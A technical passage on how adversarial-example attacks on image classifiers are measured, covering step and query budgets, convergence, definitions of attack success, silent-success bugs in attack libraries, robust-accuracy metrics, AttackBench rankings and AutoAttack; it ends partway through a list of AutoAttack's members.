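*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-evaluates published defences with attacks fitted to each, reports gains of 10% or more in some cases from attacking each image several times. One of these defences combines many small classifiers through an error-correcting code. Its original paper reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Fixing numerical problems in the loss reduced this to below 20%. Three further changes reduced it to below 5%: attacking towards each of the nine wrong classes separately, using five random starts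 for each of those attacks, and accepting a misclassified point from any step. The 2020 paper doesn't report the effect of each change separately.

### Early stopping

An attack with early stopping ends as soon as the current point fools the model. For a fixed-budget attack, this gives the same successes as a full run that accepts any misclassified point on its path, and it saves the remaining steps, but it can return a different point. In the two-pixel example, early stopping stops at the third step with a margin of −0.032, whereas the full run reaches −0.08. An attacker who wants the image to survive rounding or to fool a second model has reason to continue.

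An attack sometimes succeeds because it stops early. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an MNIST classifier paired with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The attack followed only the classifier's loss and stopped at the first point that fooled both the classifier and the detector. After the evaluators removed the classifier's randomness, this attack succeeded on every image. A run that returned the point of highest loss could have missed such points, because that loss doesn't account for the detector.

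Some papers also use the term for a decision, made before the run, to save computation by taking fewer steps.

### Steps are not queries

A query is one forward or one backward pass through the model. An ordinary step needs one of each, so T steps take 2T queries, plus one forward pass to test the last point. Using R restarts multiplies the total by R, and searching over ε multiplies it by the number of ε values tried.

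In AutoAttack, ten runs of Auto-PGD with 100 steps each take about 2,000 forward and backward passes in total. Square Attack, the ensemble's gradient-free member, can make 5,000 queries on one image, all of them forward passes. Comparing the two by iteration count would be misleading because each Auto-PGD step also needs a backward pass.

Cinà and colleagues cap each attack at 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, which is about 1,000 ordinary steps. If an attack exceeds the cap, the benchmark stops it and keeps the closest adversarial example found so far. Most implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack had to change to fit the cap, because by default they take 10,000 steps for each value of the weight c.

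Some implementations of the fast adaptive boundary attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack also use an unnecessary backward pass in each step. They need the gradient of a difference between two logits, and they compute the two gradients separately and subtract, although a single backward pass from z_a − z_b gives the same vector. At three passes per step instead of two, the cap allows 666 steps instead of 1,000. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DeepFool in ART, a widely used attack library, used 1,341 backward passes and only 269 forward passes, while the version in Foolbox used about 255 of each.

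Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by an optimality score, which is 100% if an attack always finds the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. For ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original implementation of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and ART's version scored about 26%. The gap came from restarts, since ART restarts the attack five times by default and the original runs it once.

More restarts can't reduce the number of successes at a given ε, but here the attack also had to find the smallest ε that works. Suppose each run takes 100 steps, or about 200 passes. With one run per ε, the cap allows the attack to try ten values. With five runs, each value takes about 1,000 passes, so the search ends after two. For ℓ1 it starts at ε = 10, so it would never try an ε below 5. This fits the other figures for ART's version, which still fooled the models on 98.8% of the images but with perturbations much larger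 than necessary. The low score therefore reflects the combination of a default setting and a cap. With a fixed ε and no cap, the same default would have been an advantage.

Attacks with equal query counts can have different running times. In ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Foolbox's basic iterative method and another library's projected gradient descent both used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but the first took 692 seconds and the second took 282.

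### Has the attack converged?

An attack has converged on an input when further steps no longer improve its best loss. If it stops before that, the measured robust accuracy depends partly on how many steps the evaluator chose to run.

The best-documented case is a defence from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), which trains several networks together and encourages their predictions for the wrong classes to differ. The original evaluation used 10 steps of size ε/10, which only just met the reach condition. Its own results suggested a problem. For an ensemble of five networks at ε = 0.01, accuracy was 44.2% under projected gradient descent and 41.8% under the basic iterative method. The two attacks differ only in projected gradient descent's random start, and starting away from x uses up steps when few are available.

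*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* repeated the evaluation at ε = 0.01 with the defence's own code and strengthened the attack one change at a time:

| Change, added to those above it | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (10 steps of ε/10) | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A second attack on the remaining images | 5% |
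| The second attack repeated | 0% |

Running projected gradient descent for more than 250 steps did not change the results, so it had converged by then. It still failed on some images for which the Brendel and Bethge attack found adversarial examples. That attack starts at a misclassified image far from the original image x and moves along the decision boundary towards x.

Pintor and colleagues tested the same defence on 100 images at ε = 0.031, with steps of 0.003. Ten such steps reach only 0.030, just short of ε, and robust accuracy was again 48%. It fell to 0% with 100 steps, and also with Auto-PGD.

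Both evaluations show that ten steps were far too few, but their figures are not fully consistent. Ten steps of 0.003 left 26% accuracy at ε = 0.01 in the first and 48% at ε = 0.031 in the second, although the larger ball contains the smaller one. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, even with 100 images, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way.

Pintor and colleagues also propose an automatic test for convergence. It tracks the best loss so far and flags an attack as not converged if 1% or more of the total improvement in that loss came in the last ten steps. The test flagged all 100 images in the 10-step run, which was almost inevitable because the last ten steps were the whole run. It is more informative for longer runs, and it flagged no images after 100 steps.

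More steps don't always matter. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. One network used an existing method, adversarial weight perturbation, and the other used the paper's own method, which adds random noise to an inner layer.

| Network | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 100 steps, 10 restarts |
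|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 53.92% | 53.87% | 53.92% |
| Their own | 54.61% | 54.55% | 54.57% |

Using ten times as much computation, for either more steps or more restarts, lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points. But convergence applies only to a particular attack on a particular model, and the first network is less robust than these figures suggest. Addepalli and colleagues measured its accuracy at 49.80% under a combination of six attacks with 100 steps each, which counted as successful on an input if any of the six succeeded. The further four-point drop came from changing the loss and the algorithm, and running the first attack for a thousand steps did not achieve it.

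### Accuracy as a function of the number of steps

Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, which they define as the number of steps or queries, with ε fixed. The curve shows whether and how quickly the attack levels off. They also found that how two defences rank under the same attack may depend on the number of steps.

For an attack with a fixed step size, one long run per image is enough to plot accuracy against the number of steps T. The evaluator records the first step at which each image is misclassified, and the accuracy at T is the share of images with no error up to step T, so it never rises as T grows. Auto-PGD needs a separate run for every T because T determines its checkpoints, and a longer run may fail on an image where a shorter one succeeded.

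Dong and colleagues also use the curve to evaluate defences. If one defence falls to zero accuracy after 10 steps and another only after 100, they call the second more resistant to the attack, even though both have a worst-case accuracy of zero. This resistance matters only against an attacker who can run a limited number of steps or queries. An attacker with white-box access needs little compute to run 100 steps on a small image classifier.

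### Attacks with limited computation

Computation matters more for large models and for adversarial training, which runs an attack on every batch of images. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that 20 to 100 steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once. They ask how strong an attack can be with a given total amount of computation.

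The usual way to save computation is to cut the number of steps from T to some smaller number S, so that every layer of the network does its full computation for S steps and none afterwards. Hou and colleagues instead decide for each layer and each step whether to compute the layer again or reuse its earlier output. Cutting T is the special case in which all layers stop at the same step, so the best schedule is at least as good as the best choice of S. That schedule is hard to find, because 20 layers and 100 steps give 2^2,000 possible schedules.

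Their method, Spiking-PGD, replaces the search with a threshold ρ. It relies on the fact that consecutive points on the attack path soon become very similar. On a CIFAR-10 network, the relative change in a layer's input from one step to the next,

‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖ / ‖a_t‖,

dropped rapidly in the first few steps, and it was smaller throughout in an adversarially trained network. For a linear layer A, the new output equals the old output plus A(a_t − a_{t−1}). If the relative change is below ρ, the method leaves out the second term and keeps the old output. Reusing an output would also cut the path that the gradient takes back to the input, so the method puts a substitute gradient in its place.

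Hou and colleagues report that Spiking-PGD consistently beats existing attacks given the same amount of computation, and that adversarial training with it gets comparable results with 30% of the original computation. The first claim depends on the experiments, because the argument about schedules concerns the best possible schedule and a single threshold may pick a poor one. Counting forward and backward passes overstates the method's computation, because a pass that reuses most of its layers counts as a full query.

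## When an attack on one input counts as successful

An attack takes an image x with true label y and returns an image x′. Whether it succeeded is a yes-or-no question with up to three conditions:

1. x′ is feasible, so it lies within ε of x and is a valid image.
2. f(x′) ≠ y, or f(x′) = y′ if the attack is targeted.
3. f(x) = y, so the classifier was right before the attack.

Published definitions differ on whether they require the third condition. *MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which uses attack paths to work out which pixels a prediction depends on, states all three conditions. Dong and colleagues use the third condition only for untargeted attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often require the third condition, but that some accept any x′ whose label differs from that of x.

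| Definition | Size of the perturbation | Label of x′ | Must x be correctly classified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, untargeted | at most ε | not y | yes |
| Dong and colleagues, targeted | at most ε | y′ | no |
| Carlini and colleagues | at most ε | wrong | depends on the paper |
| Zhu and colleagues | below ε | not the original class | yes |

### Below ε, or at most ε?

If "below ε" were taken literally, most successful signed attacks would count as failures. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation equals ε once one pixel has moved by ε, and signed attacks usually move many pixels that far. For example, projected gradient descent in the software library torchattacks uses ε = 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 from a random start by default. Eight steps can cross a pixel's whole allowed interval, so a pixel whose gradient never changes sign ends exactly ε from its original value, unless it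 reaches 0 or 1 first. The three-step run in the two-pixel example also used its full budget of 0.1, ending with the perturbation (0.10, −0.04).

The choice between the two rules doesn't affect whether an adversarial example exists. A neural network's logits are continuous, so if the margin is negative at some perturbation, it is also negative at a slightly shorter one. Shrinking (0.10, −0.04) by 1% gives a size of 0.099 and a margin of −0.030, which succeeds under either rule. This argument fails for eight-bit pixels, because the next size below 8/255 is 7/255.

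The strict inequality in *MFABA* is probably not deliberate, since the paper's printed algorithm stops when the label changes and never compares the perturbation with ε. Other papers also mix strict and non-strict inequalities. Carlini and colleagues allow a distance of exactly ε in their definition but write the worst-case loss as a maximum over distances below ε. Dong and colleagues discard the result of a minimum-norm attack only if the perturbation is larger than ε, but describe their accuracy curve as a count of perturbations smaller than ε.

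The "at most" rule needs a small tolerance for rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.5 + 0.1 gives about 0.60000002, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.10000002. This is more than the stored value of 0.1, so a comparison with no tolerance would reject a pixel that the attack had moved by exactly the allowed budget.

Rounding to pixel values can also change the predicted label. In the two-pixel example, the image (0.59, 0.485) has a margin of −0.0005, so the attack has succeeded. Rounding both values to the nearest multiple of 1/255 gives about (0.588, 0.486), which has a margin of 0.002 and is classified correctly. If the attacker has to submit an image file, the attack succeeds only if the rounded image is misclassified.

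An attack should be judged by the norm and budget the defence was designed for. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 1.5. An adversarial example whose perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm below 0.1 may be worth reporting, but it doesn't refute that claim, because such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image.

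### The reference label

Depending on the definition, the label the classifier gives x′ must differ from the true label or from its prediction for x. The table shows three versions of this condition applied to a picture of a cat.

| Prediction for x | Prediction for x′ | x′ differs from the true label | x′ differs from the prediction for x | x′ differs from the true label, and x was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
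| cat | dog | success | success | success |
| dog | dog | success | failure | no success |
| dog | cat | failure | success | no success |
| dog | deer | success | success | no success |

In the second row, the attacker could have returned the original image unchanged, because the classifier already gets it wrong. In the third row, the attack corrects the classifier's mistake, but it still counts as a success when measured against the classifier's original prediction. The two measures agree if only images that the classifier originally gets right are counted, because the true label and the original prediction are then the same.

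Without this requirement, a targeted attack is credited with some successes it did not cause. Dong and colleagues draw the target at random from the wrong classes and count every x′ classified as the target as a success. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so an image that the classifier already mislabels has a one-in-nine chance of having the target label before the attack begins. One of their certified defences classifies 66.3% of the clean images correctly, so an attack that returned every image unchanged would have an expected targeted success rate of 33.7%/9 ≈ 3.7% against it. Against their most accurate CIFAR-10 model, which classifies 94.1% correctly, the expected rate would be 0.7%.

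In some applications, only one kind of error matters. Carlini and colleagues mention malware detection, where defenders may only care about malicious programs that the classifier labels as benign. An attack that makes a harmless program look malicious satisfies f(x′) ≠ y, but it may not count as a success there.

### The point the attack returns

An attack can reach an adversarial example and then step past it. Suppose the margin after a distance s along a line is 0.12 − s + 2s², which is negative only between 0.2 and 0.3. Signed steps of 0.08 from zero reach 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32, then alternate between 0.24, where the margin is about −0.005, and 0.32, where it is about 0.005. An attack that returns its last point therefore succeeds with nine or eleven steps and fails with ten, although all three runs reach the adversarial example at 0.24.

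Pintor and colleagues call this a "silent success". They found the error in the projected gradient descent code of the four most widely used attack libraries, in these versions:

- CleverHans 4.0.0
- ART 1.11.0
- Foolbox 3.3.3
- Torchattacks 3.2.6

In each, the attack returns the last point on the path even if the model classifies it correctly and an earlier point was adversarial.

They then measured how often silent successes occurred in repeats of earlier evaluations, each on 100 inputs. The table gives the share of inputs with a silent success and the robust accuracy from the same run.

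| Model | Silent successes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all (images) | 23% | 67% |
| Random input transformations (images) | 33% | 32% |
| MalConv (Windows malware) | 12% | 26% |

An input with a silent success counts as robust because the returned point fails. If both figures in the first row refer to the same 100 images, returning the right point would have lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 44%. Pintor and colleagues lowered it to 9% by also averaging the loss over random perturbations and running more steps. In the second row, the share of silent successes exceeds the share of inputs that count as robust, which shouldn't be possible. The classifier in that row is random, so testing the same point twice can give different labels, which may explain the mismatch.

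Pintor and colleagues fix the error by wrapping the attack in a function that records the best point so far and returns it at the end. Stopping at the first adversarial point also works if the attacker only needs a wrong label. The finding applies to the listed versions, and later releases may differ. An evaluator can check an installed version by recording every point on the path and comparing their labels with the returned point's label.

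A similar choice arises after several attack runs on the same image. *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, recommends keeping the strongest adversarial example for each image.

Implementations can also disagree when their settings match. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* runs three implementations of projected gradient descent on the same five CIFAR-10 images. With five steps of 0.02 and ε = 0.1, two of them fool the model on all five images, and the Foolbox version does so on four. In a targeted test with ten steps and ε = 0.2, the first two succeed on all five images and the Foolbox version on only one. The tutorial doesn't explain the gap, and five images are too few to rank the libraries.

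### High loss and high confidence

Zhu and colleagues call x′ "aggressive" if it lies within the budget and has a higher loss than x, which is a weaker condition than success. In the two-pixel example, the first two signed steps both reach aggressive points because they lower the margin, but the classifier still labels these points correctly.

With cross-entropy and more than two classes, an attack can even succeed while the loss falls, as in the earlier examples with three classes.

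In a related example from *MFABA*, the scores of classes A, B and C change from (0.40, 0.50, 0.55) to (0.50, 0.65, 0.60). The prediction switches from C to B, even though C's score rises. An attacker who measured progress by the drop in C's score would think the attack was failing when it had succeeded. After softmax, C's probability does fall, from 0.356 to 0.338, which is why Zhu and colleagues use softmax outputs.

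Class B has the highest probability here, at only 0.356, so an attack can succeed without producing a confident error. Confidence matters when the classifier can abstain, or when the attacker wants x′ to fool a second model.

### Random classifiers

Some defences are random. They might rotate or shift each image by a random amount before classifying it, for example, so the same x′ can get different labels on different runs. Success is then a matter of probability:

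q(x′) = P(f(x′) ≠ y),

where x′ is fixed and the probability is over the classifier's random choices. The evaluator has to state how large q(x′) must be, for instance above 1/2. To require a correct original, the evaluator can ask for q(x) to be below the same threshold.

When a classifier is randomized, one wrong label along the attack's path is weak evidence of success. Suppose the classifier mislabels every image near x 2% of the time, whatever the attacker does, and the attack tests 100 points and stops at the first error. The probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, so the attack would appear to succeed on about 87% of images without making the classifier any less accurate. Testing the returned image again with new random choices would give an error rate of about 2%. With 100 new runs, the standard error of this estimate is at most five percentage points.

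Carlini and colleagues likewise want adversarial examples that still work under new random choices. They recommend repeating each attack step several times, because a gradient from a single run may be unreliable. A defender may keep the random choices secret if each prediction uses fresh ones, so the attacker can know their distribution but not the next draw.

Other classifiers run many times and take a vote. Addepalli and colleagues add noise to an inner layer, produce 100 predictions per image, and output the most frequent class. An attack succeeds against this system only if it changes the result of the vote. If there are two classes and each prediction is independently wrong with probability 0.4, a majority of 100 is wrong only about 2% of the time.

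### Classifiers that can reject an input

A classifier may also reject an input that looks suspicious. In deep neural rejection, one of the defences that Pintor and colleagues tested, rejection is an extra class. A rejected image therefore satisfies f(x′) ≠ y, even though the defence has worked as intended. To count only misclassified images that the classifier accepts, the success condition must require that f(x′) is neither y nor the rejection class.

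The attack's loss has to match the condition for success. In the original evaluation of deep neural rejection, the attack sometimes moved images into the rejection class and got stuck there, and robust accuracy was 75%. Pintor and colleagues changed the attack to avoid that class and ran it longer, which reduced robust accuracy to 3%.

Whether forcing a rejection counts as a success depends on the consequences of the rejection. Addepalli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that stops making predictions at high speed can be dangerous, because the driver may not be able to take over in time. They therefore report three shares of the test images over a set of six attacks. The table compares their method with confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains a network to give adversarial inputs low confidence so that it can reject them. The results are for CIFAR-10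 at ε = 8/255, with a threshold that rejects at most 10% of the clean images.

| Method | Accepted and right under every attack | Accepted and wrong under at least one | Rejected under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.00% | 8.52% | 100.00% |
| Addepalli and colleagues | 43.16% | 33.69% | 47.42% |

The last two columns overlap, because one attack may get an image rejected while another gets it accepted with a wrong label.

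If only accepted errors count, the attacks succeed on 8.52% of images against CCAT and 33.69% against the other method, so CCAT looks far more robust. If rejections count too, the success rates are 100% and 56.84%, and CCAT looks less robust.

The 8.52% is probably too low. Addepalli and colleagues also report that CCAT wrongly accepted 36.5% of adversarial examples at 3/255, under an attack designed for it, and all those perturbations are also allowed at 8/255. Random noise is enough to make CCAT reject most images. With noise of 1/255, it rejected 78.60% of CIFAR-10 images, while an ordinary network classified 92.4% of the noisy images correctly.

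If the detector is separate from the classifier, x′ has to fool the classifier and pass the detector. Pintor and colleagues attacked such a defence with Auto-PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 3% with the cross-entropy loss but 68% with the DLR loss, because the attack with DLR couldn't avoid rejection.

### Attacks computed on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes x′ on a surrogate model and submits it to the target model. Success depends only on the labels the target assigns, whether or not x′ also fools the surrogate. If the definition requires a correct label for the original image, the target must be the model that assigns it.

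Pintor and colleagues describe a defence that JPEG-compresses each image before classifying it and distorts the gradients with an extra layer. Attacks computed on a surrogate, the network without the compression, left robust accuracy at 74% (DeepFool), 51% (Auto-PGD on cross-entropy) and 70% (Auto-PGD on DLR). An attack that approximated the gradients of the parts missing from the surrogate and aimed for confident errors left it at about 1%. DeepFool's images transferred badly because the attack stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may lie elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues recommend transferring images that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence.

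The returned-point problem takes a different form in transfer attacks. AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example on the model it is attacking. This is harmless when that model is also the target, but in a transfer attack the target receives an unchanged image, even though some point on the path might have fooled it. Pintor and colleagues say this has led to flawed evaluations.

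Testing every point on the path against the target would avoid the problem, but it requires giving the attacker more access to the target. In a 100-step attack, the attacker submits 101 images, including the starting point, instead of one, and needs to see the target's output for each. An evaluation that accepts a success anywhere on the path should therefore count these queries toward the attack's budget.

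## Success rates over a dataset and across budgets

Attacking a test set gives one result per input, and evaluators summarize these results as a rate, a distance or a curve. Two papers can use the same definition of success for one input and still report different rates for the same run, because they count different inputs.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

If a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test inputs before an attack and 540 of those 900 after it, the attack has caused 360 new errors on top of the 100 initial ones.

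| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New errors, over initially correct inputs | 360/900 | 40% |
| All errors, over all inputs | 460/1,000 | 46% |
| New errors, over all inputs | 360/1,000 | 36% |
| Robust accuracy | 540/1,000 | 54% |

Any of the first three rows could be called the "attack success rate". Dong and colleagues use the first for untargeted attacks. The second is used by Cinà and colleagues, who count an input as a success at budget ε if its distance is at most ε, with a distance of zero for inputs that are misclassified from the start. Their robust accuracy is one minus this rate, which is 54% here. Scionis and colleagues, and Croce and Hein, also report robust accuracy over all test inputs. The 36% is the drop in accuracy from 90% to 54%.

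If A is the accuracy before the attack (the clean accuracy) and R is the robust accuracy, the three rates are 1 − R/A, 1 − R and A − R. A reader can convert one into another if the paper also gives A.

Dong and colleagues define accuracy under attack slightly differently, as the share of all inputs classified correctly after the attack, whether or not they were before. Suppose the attack also corrects 10 of the 100 initial errors. Accuracy under this definition is then 550/1,000, or 55%, while the success rate over initially correct inputs is still 40%. Converting this accuracy to a success rate gives 1 − 0.55/0.9, or about 39%, instead of 40%. An evaluator can avoid this error by leaving initially misclassified inputs unchanged.

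The choice of denominator can also change which model looks better. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and 43.48% for a 2020 defence by Pang and others, which puts the first network slightly ahead. But the second is ahead by success rate, since the attacks succeeded on 46.2% of the images it initially classified correctly, compared with 49.5% for the first. The rankings differ because the first network has a higher clean accuracy, 87.14% compared with 80.89%.

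### Targeted success rates

A targeted success rate also depends on how the targets are chosen. Suppose an attack can reach exactly three of the nine wrong classes on every CIFAR-10 image. Its success rate is 33% with random targets, 100% with the easiest target for each image, and 0% with the hardest. Dong and colleagues use random targets and divide the number of successes by the total number of inputs.

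An attacker can also use targeted runs to carry out an untargeted attack. The untargeted problem is never harder in theory, because any wrong class will do, but Carlini and colleagues note that trying each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than one untargeted run. Using Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, Croce and Hein compared five untargeted runs from random starts with nine targeted runs, one for each of the highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points. On MNIST the untargeted runs usually did better. Nine runs take more computation than five, which may explain some of the smaller gaps but probably not the largest.

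### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so every rate has a sampling error. For a share p measured on n independently drawn inputs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At a robust accuracy of 54%, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points for 100 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so with 1,000 images it runs from 51% to 57%. Cinà and colleagues use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 images from ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues use 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm.

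A comparison between two attacks is more precise if both run on the same images, because most images give the same result for both. Of n images, let b be the number that only the first attack breaks and c the number that only the second breaks. The success rates differ by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. For example, with n = 1,000, b = 30 and c = 10, the difference is 2 points and its standard error is about 0.6 points. With two separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

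These formulas cover only the choice of images. They don't cover the possibility that a stronger attack would have broken more of them.

### The robustness–perturbation curve

All the rates so far are for one ε. To see the others, let d_i be the distance at which the attack first succeeds on input i. It is zero if the classifier is wrong before the attack and infinite if the attack never succeeds. The robustness–perturbation curve is

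ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d_i > ε)/N,

where N is the number of inputs. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, ρ(0) = A. It drops by 1/N at each input's distance and never rises. Cinà and colleagues call it the security evaluation curve. A minimum-norm attack gives all the distances in one run per input, and a fixed-budget attack needs a search over ε.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the curve partly because it reveals broken attacks. With no limit on the perturbation, every attack should succeed on every input, since it can turn the image into one of another class. The horizontal axis should therefore extend until accuracy reaches zero, and a curve that levels off above zero indicates a mistake in the attack. The median ℓ2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a median adversarial distance above 9 is impossible for any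 classifier.

### Median distance and area

The median distance is the ε at which the curve falls to one half. It is finite if the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs, whereas a single failure makes the mean infinite. Papers that report a mean therefore usually leave out the failures, which makes an attack that fails on the hard images look stronger than it is.

Dong and colleagues give both the median distance and the accuracy at a fixed budget. These are their results for the basic iterative method under ℓ∞ on six CIFAR-10 classifiers:

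| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Median distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 0.002 | 0.0% |
| DeepDefense | 79.7% | 0.001 | 0.0% |
| Convex (certified training) | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.030 | 48.3% |
| TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 84.9% | 0.037 | 56.8% |

Accuracy at 8/255 doesn't distinguish the first two classifiers, although one has twice the median distance of the other. For the third and fourth rows, the two measures rank the classifiers in opposite orders of robustness. The random self-ensemble starts almost 20 points ahead of the convex defence but is more than 10 points behind it at 8/255, so their curves must cross in between.

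A third summary, the area under the curve up to some limit E, uses every budget in that range:

area(E) = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = E.

The area is the mean of the distances, with every distance above E replaced by E. To see this, write ρ(ε) as an average over the inputs of an indicator that is 1 if d_i > ε and 0 otherwise. The integral of the average is the average of the integrals. For one input, the indicator is 1 from ε = 0 up to d_i, or up to E if d_i is larger, and 0 after that. Its integral is therefore min(d_i, E), and

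area(E) = (min(d_1, E) + ... + min(d_N, E))/N.

An input that the model misclassifies before the attack adds nothing to the sum, and a failed attack adds E. This cap keeps the mean finite while still counting the failures. The area is smaller for stronger attacks and larger for more robust models.

Areas are hard to compare across models because a small area can result from a strong attack, a weak model, or a model that was inaccurate to begin with.

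### AttackBench's optimality score

Cinà and colleagues designed the score in their AttackBench benchmark to remove this dependence on the model. For each input, they take the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found. These best-known distances have a curve of their own, and E is the ε at which it reaches zero, which is the largest best-known distance. The local optimality of an attack on one model is

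(A · E − area of the attack)/(A · E − area of the best-known distances).

(The formula as printed has ρ(E) in place of the clean accuracy A, but the explanation makes clear that A is meant.)

If an attack breaks an input at distance d below E, it succeeds on that input at every budget from d to E, a range of length E − d. Apart from a factor of 1/N, the formula's numerator adds up these lengths over the initially correct inputs, and the denominator does the same for the best-known distances. Suppose the classifier is right on four inputs with best-known distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, so E = 4. One attack finds distances of 1, 3 and 4 on the first three inputs and fails on the last.

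| Input | Best-known distance | Range up to 4 | This attack's distance | Range up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | | 4 |

The score is 4/6, or 0.67. The areas give the same result. The area is (1 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3 for the attack and 2.5 for the best-known distances, so the score is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.67.

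The attack loses nothing by failing on the fourth input, because that input determines E and so even the best attack has a range of zero there. All of the loss comes from the second and third inputs.

A single very robust input can also raise the score a lot. If the fourth best-known distance were 10 instead of 4, the best-known ranges would be 9, 8, 7 and 0, and this attack's would be 9, 7, 6 and 0. The score would rise to 22/24, or 0.92, with no change in what the attack found. High scores are therefore easier to reach on models with a few unusually robust inputs, and a gap of a few points can mean different things on different models.

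Global optimality is the mean of an attack's local scores over all the models. An attack that scores 95% on four models and 60% on a fifth gets 88%, so one unusual defence can change the order of attacks with similar scores.

### AttackBench's rankings

The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. Cinà and colleagues ran them with their default settings wherever these fitted the query cap. The CIFAR-10 models are an undefended network and four defended ones, including one that obscures its gradients. On ImageNet there are an undefended network and three adversarially trained ones, and the benchmark leaves out implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10. (The paper counts 815 experiments, but its breakdown of 102 implementations on five models and 35 on four gives 650.)

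| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% | Auto-PGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% | Targeted Auto-PGD |

PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) is a minimum-norm attack. Targeted Auto-PGD runs once for each of several wrong classes and keeps the best result. Only the ℓ0 ranking has a clear winner, since the top two attacks are within three points of each other in the other norms. Auto-PGD does well throughout, although it is a fixed-budget attack and must search for the smallest ε. This search makes it slower. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, it took about three times as long as PDPGD and scored less than one point higher.

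No attack scored 100%, so each one missed some perturbations that another found. Cinà and colleagues take this as a reason to combine attacks.

Their tables also list a "success rate", the share of images on which an attack succeeds at any distance. This is a poor measure of an attack's quality. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, FGSM succeeded on 97.6% of images but scored only 62.9% for optimality, because it often needed far larger perturbations than other attacks did. A low success rate without a limit on ε suggests a fault in the code or the set-up. Foolbox's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack succeeded on only 42.9% of images, although it starts from a misclassified image and should always be able to return at least that image. Its starting procedure probably failed to find such an image for the rest.

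Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise the benchmark and add no new experiments. They name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the consistently strong attacks. They also connect the results to regulation, since the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and a certificate based on a weak attack could be worthless. Their main example is the gap in Auto-PGD's score between two libraries with different restart settings. Anyone who tested a model only with the weaker version would have overestimated its robustness. (Their formula for the success rate tests the label of the original input x. It only makes sense with the attacked input in its place.)

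### AutoAttack

Attacks are easy to combine once their results are stored per input. An input counts as broken if at least one attack breaks it, and its distance is the smallest that any attack found. Robust accuracy under the combined attack is therefore never higher than under the strongest single attack.

How much a second attack lowers robust accuracy depends on how many of the inputs it breaks were already broken by the first. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose the second attack also breaks 360 of the 900 initially correct ones. Robust accuracy against the two attacks together is 54% if these are the same 360 inputs, and 18% if they are 360 different ones. Both cases give the same two success rates, which is why Carlini and colleagues ask for results per input. Per-input results also make it possible to compare two defences when each is better against a different attack.

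Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed combination of this kind, with four members:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, one run
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, for nine target classes
- the fast adaptive boundary attack, in a targeted version, for nine target classes
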